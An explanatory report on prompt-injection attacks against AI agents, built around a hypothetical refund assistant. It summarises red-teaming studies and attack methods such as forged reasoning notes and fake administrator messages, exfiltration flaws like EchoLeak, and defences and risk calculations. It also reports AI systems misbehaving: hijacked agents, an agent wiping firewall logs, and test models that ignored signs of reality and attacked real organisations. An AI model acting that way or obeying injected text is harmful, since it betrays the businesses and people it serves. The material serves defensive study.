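The retailer has no practical way to inspect the data used to train a model it buys. But if it wanted to train the assistant further on ten years of customer e-mails, it would have to consider screening them, because fraudsters wrote some of them.

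### A competition with 464 attackers

Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were research projects or additions to other models. A public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan AI found that leading commercial models resist attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included agents that used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

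The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A supplier could therefore truthfully quote either 0.5% of attempts or 35% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

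The attackers had advantages that real attackers would lack. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked suppliers to turn off any additional filters, and most of the models answered without a reasoning step. Effort was uneven, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the results. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of what will happen to a business.

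For the refund assistant, though, the rates are too low, because an attack had to hide the harmful action to count as a success. A fraudster who e-mails the retailer doesn't need to hide it, since the assistant's reply goes to the fraudster. The share of attempts that triggered the action is therefore more relevant. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so, and only about half of those also met the other criteria, such as concealment. For stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, between 1% and 3% of attempts triggered the action.

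The researchers also tried a selection of successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore practise on one system and use the result on another. A fraudster can also try 300 e-mails on a rented copy of the retailer's model and send the retailer only the best one, which weakens the objection to adaptive tests that a retailer would notice 300 strange e-mails from the same person.

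### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Trained defences failed because the attacks in their training data were fixed or weak. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) instead trained against strong, changing attacks at OpenAI, on a scale similar to the company's largest training runs of this type. The researchers included Milad Nasr, who led the work on the 12 broken defences.

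They trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models:

1. GPT-Red receives a simulated task that a defender is carrying out, such as reading e-mails, and may alter one item that the defender will see.
2. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results, and submits its best attack.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that a real attacker could not have made.
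4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes its original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, similar to the problem Zorz reports. Using several defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

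OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. One kind of attack, which had been the most effective strategy in Gray Swan's competition, imitates the model's reasoning notes so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9% of the time. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 in scenarios modelled on the competition that they had kept out of training, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted all but one of a set of attacks that people had written for the competition, and the researchers attributed the exception to a grading mistake.

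This is the best evidence that training can work. The gains are large, they extend to scenarios that were not included in the model's training, and they fit what researchers had learned from image recognition. The GPT-5.6 tests also left out the safeguards that OpenAI puts around the model, so the complete system should be harder to attack successfully.

The evidence still has gaps, and OpenAI's researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-5.6, and the most demanding tests used GPT-Red, the attacker that had helped to train it. GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which the researchers held back for testing, were harder to resist. Across these and other material kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. GPT-Red was trained less on attacks spread over several messages or hidden in images, and the latter matter to the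 retailer because its customers send photographs of cracked kettles.

GPT-Red also attacked a small business run by an AI agent, a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers through a messaging service. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Its messages contained false information suggesting they came from a trusted administrator. The refund assistant would have to withstand similar attacks.

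### The result depends on the attacker

By the autumn of 2026, people were struggling to beat the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure comes from reusing attacks that people had developed on other models, which is closer to a fixed test than an adaptive one, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

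The researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, made up of 16 AI agents working in teams of two. The agents share notes and see which wordings have come closest to success. In each of 100 scenarios, the defending model performs an everyday task, such as booking a tutoring session, while the agents try to make it use an unrelated tool, for instance to record someone's blood pressure. Together, the agents may try up to 320 attacks per scenario.

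With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the swarm beat Gemini 4 Argon as the defender in 34 of the 100 scenarios. It beat Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run, in 99 scenarios each. If a retailer had chosen one of these three for its low price, the model itself would have provided almost no protection in this test.

The researchers also tested different attackers, counting only the first 150 tries. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker succeeded in.

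| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

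Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker attackers in every scenario, so a tester who had only those attackers might have called it secure. With the same number of tries, the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when it was allowed up to 320 tries. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the defence and the attacker. It also depends on when the test was run, since better attacking models keep arriving. Other runs in the study suggest that the attacker need not be the best model available. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Gemini 4 Argon about 3% of the time, and nobody can withdraw them from the people who have downloaded them.

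A business can draw only limited conclusions from the study. Google's defences outside the model were off in the main tests. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 had only 25 tries per scenario against Gemini 3.6 Flash and still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The tasks and the number of tries differed from the main tests, so comparing the results does not show how much the outside defences helped. The study also left out commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

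The researchers deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals in the main tests. A model may refuse to delete someone's files because it recognises the danger, even though it has accepted the attacker's authority to give orders. Harmless goals remove danger as a reason to refuse, so the tests can show whether the model accepts that authority. They may also make attacks look easier than harmful ones would be. The refund assistant falls between the harmless and harmful cases because issuing a refund is part of its normal work, so the action itself need not alert the model.

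The attack success rates of 4% for GPT-5.6 and 34% for Gemini 4 Argon can't be compared, because the attackers and the scoring were different. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while Google's is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 320 attempts succeeded. An adviser has no sound basis for ranking the two models until someone runs the same adaptive attacker against both.

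Wallace and colleagues hope that each improved defender will help to train a better attacker, and each better attacker a better defender. Kurakin and colleagues worry that attackers will keep pace, and advise developers not to rely only on training the model. The table offers some support for both views. When each Gemini model attacks itself, successes fall from 83 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13 for Gemini 4 Argon, with 18 and 27 for the models between them, so defence has on the whole gained on attack from one generation to the next. But a business does not replace its model whenever a stronger attacker appears. If the retailer had built its assistant on Gemini 3.8 Flash and kept it, an attacker who switched from that model to Gemini 4 Argon would have succeeded in 66 scenarios instead of 27.

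## Controls that limit what an AI system can do

A deterministic safeguard is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so nothing the model outputs can change it. If the retailer's payment system refuses every refund above a set amount, a fraudster who has taken complete control of the assistant still cannot get more than that in one payment. The payment system does not have to recognise the attack, so the limit holds whether the fraudster used an old attacking model or the newest one. However, the rule also stops some honest customers, and it covers only what its author thought of.

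### Permissions, isolation and limits

Least privilege means giving a system only the access that its task requires. The refund assistant has to find the order that an e-mail is about and refund it. It does not need to change addresses or send money to arbitrary cards. Much depends on how developers build the tools. With `pay(card, amount)`, anyone who misleads the model can choose both the card and the amount. With `refund(order)`, the payment software looks up the price and returns the money to the card that paid, so an attacker cannot choose either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends substitutions of this kind, such as replacing a general command that can find files and also run programs with a tool that only searches. It also recommends that an agent never have wider access to records than the person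 it is serving.

If the assistant isn't allowed to accept new cards, a customer whose card has expired has to wait for an employee. After enough complaints, somebody will propose letting the assistant accept them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly from the start, for example by letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

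Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, or sandbox, from which it can reach only the systems on a list, so it cannot damage any others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it again for each new capability. Isolation also does not prevent harm through the channels the agent needs to do its job. For example, the refund assistant has to answer customers, and an answer can reveal another customer's address.

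Spending and rate limits restrict how much the assistant can do in a given time. A cap on each refund is weak alone because a fraudster can ask repeatedly, so the retailer also needs a cap on the daily total. But a daily cap lets the person with a grudge use up the allowance early in the day, leaving genuine customers without refunds until the next day. Allowing only one refund per order makes the allowance harder to use up. Payment limits don't protect customer records, so the retailer would also need to limit how many orders the assistant may look up in an hour.

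### Checking the output in ordinary code

Software can also check a model's output before it takes effect. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested such a check in April 2026. They built a chatbot on Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off the model's own safety filters, and put three secrets, including an authentication token, into its hidden instructions. A second program then searched adaptively for prompts that would extract the secrets, trying ten per round.

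The researchers compared nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined. Each single defence that relied on the model eventually leaked most or all of what it was protecting. Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds. The same kind of rules placed at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted 277 rounds. After 25 rounds they had leaked only fragments, so they would have passed a short test.

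No hidden instructions leaked through the output filter, which compared every reply with those instructions and blocked any reply that repeated part of them. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, but their six runs of 5,000 would come to 30,000, so the figure probably applies to each of the two configurations that included the filter.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter blocked replies that contained the secrets word for word, and the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply spelling out the token letter by letter could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They also found that the model-based defences worked better together than alone. With everything except the output filter switched on, 23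 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the worst score was too low for any secret to have leaked in full.

A check isn't reliable just because it uses ordinary code. The screening of incoming messages also used fixed rules, backed by a model, and it failed after 39 rounds. Those rules had to cover every way of asking for the secrets, whereas the output filter needed only the text it was protecting.

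Harmful actions seldom contain text that a filter can recognise in this way. A refund to a liar produces the same request to the payment system as a refund to an honest customer, perhaps for the same amount. Software can check that the order exists, that the return period has not ended and that nobody has already refunded it, but not whether the kettle was cracked. The April test is therefore good evidence for filtering known secrets (or, better, keeping them out of the prompt, as the researchers also recommend), but it does not show that an output filter would stop bad refunds.

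### Separating the plan from the e-mail

In the assistant's original design, one model reads the e-mail and also decides what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so instructions hidden in the results cannot reach it. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, the list might include finding a customer's last order or opening the password page. The chatbot cannot help customers whose requests fall outside the list. The design suits the refund assistant badly, because "refund this order" would have to be on the list and a stranger's e-mail could cause the model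 to select it.

In a second design, plan-then-execute, the agent chooses its steps before it reads anything untrusted. If someone asks the agent to e-mail the day's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry cannot make it e-mail anybody else, but can still change the e-mail's contents. At the retailer, the plan would already include a refund, so an attacker would only need to change details such as which card receives it. The retailer therefore has to protect the details of an action as well as the choice of action.

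CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is one of the best-known attempts to do this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as an example of a design in which the model writes a short program before any untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software then runs the program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft that keeps planning as it runs but hides untrusted data from the planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups the two because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's prompt and use labels on the data to decide which actions to allow.

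With a design like CaMeL, the refund assistant would work as follows.

1. The planning model receives the retailer's instructions, a list of tools and the news that an e-mail has arrived. It does not receive the e-mail itself. It writes this program:

```
order = find_order(email.sender)
damaged = reader("Does the sender report damage? yes/no", email.body)
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order, order.card)
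```

2. Software labels each piece of data by its source. The body of the e-mail is untrusted, and so is anything that a model derives from it. The sender's address can count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it. The order record is then trusted too, because the software found it by using that address.

3. A second model, the reader, receives the body of the e-mail. It has no tools, and the software accepts only "yes" or "no" as its answer. If a hidden note fools the reader, it can return the wrong one of the two, but it cannot start a payment.

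4. Before each action, software checks the labels against the retailer's policy. One rule might be that the card for a refund must come from a trusted source. If the planning model had made a mistake and written a program that paid the card named in the e-mail, the software would refuse. A rule for confidential data might be that the assistant may send an order record only to the customer who placed the order.

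The note in white letters, supposedly from the accounts department, now fails even if nobody recognises it as an attack. The program never requests a card number, and the policy would reject any card number taken from the e-mail. An instruction to send the attacker a list of recent orders also fails.

A customer can still get a refund by lying about the kettle. The refund depends on the reader's answer, which depends on the e-mail, so a policy that let nothing untrusted influence a payment would block every refund. Costa and colleagues allow exceptions where the untrusted answer carries very little information. A "yes" is too short to contain an injected instruction, and in their example it means only that somebody has asked for a meeting. At the retailer, however, it determines whether the company pays a refund. The design limits an attacker to what a dishonest customer could do by lying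 to an employee.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack that assumed knowledge of the agent's tools. By the researchers' own count, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against the full version, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. One reason they gave for discounting such cases was that the policy permitted the action, as with some Slack messages. A business should look closely at permitted actions, because they may be all an attacker needs.

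The protection made the agent considerably less useful. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each version completed when it was not under attack. The middle column shows results for an agent that is subject to the policy but still uses a single model to read everything.

| Kind of task | No protection | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
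| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

A better planning model recovers some of the loss. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and today's models would probably do better. But no model can recover all of it, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent. A business can expect less from such a design the more its tasks require the agent to follow instructions in messages from strangers.

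Testing with a fixed attack is less of a problem for FIDES than for detectors, because FIDES enforces its rule however the attack is worded. A test mainly checks for programming mistakes. But the rule depends on correct labels. If the retailer labels a supplier's database as trusted and an attacker can write to it, FIDES will let the attacker's data through. Costa and colleagues also exclude some indirect leaks. Someone who can observe which actions an agent takes may be able to infer part of the confidential data that led to them.

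### Human approval

When no rule can determine whether to allow an agent's action, many businesses have a person approve it. Software can block the action until someone clicks "approve", but it can't ensure that the person has noticed any problem with it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. The share drops to about a third without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly nine in ten approved and many users would have welcomed.

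A separate group in Yan's study set standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. They answered about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, but having fewer prompts did not make them more careful. People in all the groups still felt that they had a high degree of control. The comparison between groups is rough, because the participants who set rules saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. The study also did not involve an attacker or real money.

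There is evidence that programmers approve AI agents' permission prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands. But according to the website Hyrax, testers in the tests behind the new default stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users did reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to one substantial question than to a long series of small ones.

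Anthropic used its results to argue for an automatic classifier, which stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. This is a strong argument for using the classifier to catch an agent's routine mistakes. But the classifier is a detector, and its 89% rate is weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who can practise against it.

Boredom with approval prompts is only one reason user review can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, for instance because it named a script without including what the script would do. Some cases fall into both groups. All the reports describe failures, so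 they can't be used to estimate how often review works.

An employee at the retailer could face a similar difficulty if the approval screen shows the assistant's own summary of a claim. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts did worse than other participants. This is a reason for the screen to take the price, card and delivery record directly from the order system and to show the customer's original e-mail, although the experiment was not specifically about approval prompts.

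Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. An employee might approve an e-mailed request to update the card on Ann's account. The next day, a colleague might approve a refund to the card on Ann's account. Each action is normal on its own, but together they send the refund to a stranger. To catch this, the refund approval screen would have to show that the card was changed the day before at the request of an unverified sender.

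The retailer would do better to have software pay routine refunds to the original card and send an employee only the cases that raise a specific concern, with that concern shown on the screen. Yan's results suggest that some bad refunds will still get through.

### Logging and reversal

Logs let a business discover an attack and work out what it has lost, but they do not prevent attacks. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every use of a tool. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed requests to a tool may be the first warning. The retailer will not get that warning if the fraudster has already practised on a rented copy of the model. The logs also collect customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the retailer must then protect too.

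An AI agent with broad permissions may be able to destroy evidence of misuse. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad write access. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The company should have kept its logs where the agent could not write to them.

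Evidence of an attack on an AI system is sometimes on the provider's computers rather than the customer's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden text in an e-mail could make the tool send data from the user's inbox to an outside address. The request went out from the provider's computers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might have recorded nothing. The retailer should therefore ask its supplier which logs the supplier will share.

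Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an agent's action as well as whether they had permitted it. The retailer can make refunds reversible by holding each one for a day before the money leaves. This gives employees time to notice 30 refunds for the same model of kettle, but it also makes honest customers wait a day longer. The retailer cannot take back an address once the assistant has e-mailed it to a stranger, so it has more reason to block leaks in advance than to block wrong payments.

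### Sound principles, badly applied

In the agencies' hypothetical scenario described earlier, an attacker turned a company's purchasing agent into a confused deputy. The company had permissions and logs, but it had made the permissions broad to reduce friction and checked them only once, when it launched the system. Other agents later came to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. A company could make these mistakes without being unusually careless.

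*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a real example, a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their e-mails and files. Copilot had this flaw despite several layers of protection. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could fetch the e-mail together with internal files, and its answer would then cause the employee's software to send some of the files' contents to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything.

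Microsoft had a detector for prompt injections, but the wording of the e-mail got past it. Microsoft also had two safeguards in ordinary code. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not cover every way of writing a link. The other was a list of approved internet addresses from which the chat window could load images. This rule worked as written, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request, so data could leave through an approved address. Reddy and Gujral would also have kept outside e-mails separate from internal files, the separation that CaMeL and FIDES enforce.

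Aim Security discovered EchoLeak and reported it privately in early 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that May. EchoLeak was a serious hole in a widely used assistant, but SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

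Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure of isolation that year. Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers as an exercise. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

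The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

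Everyone involved thought the isolation was in place, but it existed only as a sentence in a prompt. The steps that Anthropic says could have prevented the incidents include checking every route to the internet beforehand. The retailer can similarly check its own safeguards. Before launch, an employee should tell the refund tool to pay a card that is not on the order and confirm that the payment system rejects the payment. Somebody should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the assistant or the retailer connects it to a new tool.

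## Residual risk when nobody knows how well a control works

The retailer has a refund cap that an employee can check in a minute and an e-mail detector that will stop an unknown number of attacks. The head of customer service still needs an estimate of the risk that remains with both controls in place. The usual calculation works well for controls like the cap, but it handles ones like the detector badly.

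### The usual formula

Risk managers often measure a security risk as an expected yearly loss. They multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the cost of a success. Inherent risk is the expected loss with no controls running, and residual risk is the expected loss with them running. *Quantifying the Qualitative Technology Risk Assessment*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, adds that residual risk depends on how well the controls suit the assets and risks involved. The same detector could leave a small risk at a newspaper that uses AI to sort readers' letters and a large one at a retailer that uses AI to pay refunds.

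The usual formula is:

`residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)`

*ISC2 Governance, Risk and Compliance (CGRC) Practice Question*, from the professional certification study site Crucial Exams, describes a reporting system with an inherent risk score of 48 (impact 8 × likelihood 6). An assessor finds the controls 75% effective, so the residual score is 48 × 0.25, or 12.

The formula is always true if "effectiveness" means the share of the expected loss that the controls remove. But nobody can work out that share without already knowing the residual risk, so in practice people use a figure that is easier to get, such as the share of known attacks that a detector blocked in its supplier's tests. The two figures can differ widely because real attackers are not limited to the attacks the supplier tested.

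A single residual score also doesn't show whether the likelihood or the impact fell. In the practice question, 12 could mean that the likelihood dropped from 6 to 1.5 or that the impact dropped from 8 to 2. A retailer would face a rare loss that could ruin it in the first case and a regular loss that it can absorb in the second.

### Where the formula breaks down

Suppose the retailer's inherent risk is £500,000 a year (an invented figure, like all the retailer's figures in this section). A detector that is 99% effective leaves £5,000, one that is 90% effective leaves £50,000, and one that is 40% effective leaves £300,000. Dropping from 99% to 90% multiplies the remaining risk by ten. A supplier therefore needs very accurate measurements to support a claim of very high effectiveness, and the adaptive tests described earlier leave a much wider gap than nine percentage points.

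Even a good measurement goes out of date. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) warns in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) that AI systems can change their behaviour when developers update the model, and that new weaknesses can appear after a system is in use. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The real improvement may be smaller, because participants had developed many of the attacks on the older model and had not had a chance to adapt to the newer one.

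An update can also make a control worse. Suppose the retailer's detector is 95% effective for eleven months, then an update cuts this to 50% for one month before the retailer notices. If attacks arrive evenly, that month accounts for nearly half of the year's expected loss. The share is larger if attackers notice the change and concentrate their attacks in that month.

Businesses with several controls often apply the formula once for each. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to including cybersecurity in a company's overall risk management, does something similar with an event tree. This diagram follows an attack past each defence in turn and multiplies the chances that each fails. In the guide's example, an attack has about a 15% chance of passing every layer and stealing data, and the theft would cost $1.4 million, so the exposure is about $205,000.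 As with the two filters described earlier, this estimate is too low if the analyst tests each layer separately and the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

Assuming that detectors fail independently can greatly understate the residual risk. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, they reduce the retailer's expected loss from £500,000 to £500 a year. If there is also a 5% chance that somebody finds a style of wording that defeats all three for the whole year, the expected loss rises to about £25,500, almost all of it from that possibility. Buying a fourth detector of the same kind would save less than £500.

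### Reading an attack success rate

Estimates of effectiveness usually start from an attack success rate, such as the 0.5% measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. That rate applies only to attacks, so a retailer that receives 2,000 e-mails a day, nearly all from honest customers, should expect fewer than ten successful attacks a day. But attackers can try again, so the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds may be much higher than 0.5%.

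If every attempt had its own separate 0.5% chance, an attacker would fail each time with a chance of 0.995. The chance of at least one success in 200 tries would be:

`1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%`

The attempts are not independent, however, because an attack that has worked once often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. Other attacks may never work, however often they are sent. If one wording in 100 works half the time and the rest never work, the average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt. But if each attacker picks one wording and sends it 200 times, only 1% of attackers would ever succeed, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. That 1% would succeed about 100 times each.

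The competition results suggest some clustering of this kind. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap, but some scenarios also seem to have been much harder than others.

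Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers see what fails and try something better. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, a team of attacking agents beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios with 150 tries per scenario, and in 34 with up to 320. If every try had the same chance of success, the agents would have won in only about 26 scenarios with 320 tries. A fraudster who has practiced on a rented copy of the model may have a far better chance than 0.5%, even with the first e-mail to the retailer.

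The 63% figure is therefore probably too high for someone who keeps sending the same copied text, and may be too low for a skilled attacker who practises. The retailer should also expect an attacker who succeeds once to succeed again.

Published rates may count attempts, scenarios or attackers:

| Rate | What it measures | Competition result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Share of tries that succeed | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
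| Per scenario | Share of tasks in which at least one try succeeds | 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Per attacker | Share of people who succeed at least once, counting all their tries | Very uneven: the 50 most active of 464 participants produced about 88% of the successes |

Success rates per attempt are useful for comparing models that the same people attacked in the same way, but they depend on how testers define an attempt, which can vary. Participants in the competition could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

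A rate per attacker is closest to what the retailer needs, because its losses begin with a person who has decided to rob it and can send as many e-mails as they like. But this rate depends heavily on who the attackers are. An average over all 464 participants would poorly describe both the beginners and the experts.

Dziemian and colleagues also tested most attacks only once on each model, although the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on another.

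### The refund assistant in figures

The retailer can avoid the problem of counting e-mails by counting campaigns instead. A campaign is everything one attacker does until they succeed or give up. Suppose the retailer expects between 1 and 20 campaigns a year, each with between a 1% and a 60% chance of success with the detector running. The range for the chance of success is wide because the detector might stop nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

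The cost of a successful campaign depends on the payment system. If the system caps each refund and stops all refunds when the day's total reaches a limit, the cost is £10,000. Without these controls, the thefts might continue until somebody checks the monthly accounts, and the cost is £400,000.

| | 1 campaign, 1% chance of success | 20 campaigns, 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss with the cap and halt | £100 | £120,000 |
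| Expected yearly loss without them | £4,000 | £4.8 million |

For any given number of campaigns and chance of success, the cap and halt divide the expected loss by 40, so the retailer can see that they are worth having without knowing anything about the detector. The highest figure with the cap is well above the lowest figure without it only because the two figures are for very different attackers.

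The retailer can't value the detector in the same way. Suppose that 60% of campaigns would succeed without it. With the detector, the success rate could be anywhere from 1%, if it is excellent, to 60%, if it is useless. With 20 campaigns a year and the cap in place, the detector would save between nothing and £118,000 a year. If the supplier charges £15,000 a year, the retailer can't tell whether the detector would save more than it costs.

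Without the cap, the same detector would save anything from nothing to £4.7 million. So the cap also reduces the cost of being wrong about the detector, which is a good reason to set up the cap first.

### The worst single year

An expected loss is an average over many possible years, but a business has to survive each year it actually faces. With one campaign a year and a 1% chance of success, the retailer's expected loss without a cap is £4,000 a year. That average combines a 99% chance of losing nothing in a given year with a 1% chance of losing £400,000. With the cap, a successful campaign would cost £10,000.

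The same thing happens in the middle of the range. With five campaigns that each have a 10% chance of success, the expected loss without the cap is £200,000. If the campaigns are independent, about 59% of years have no loss, but about 8% have two or more successful campaigns and cost at least £800,000. With the cap, those years cost at least £20,000.

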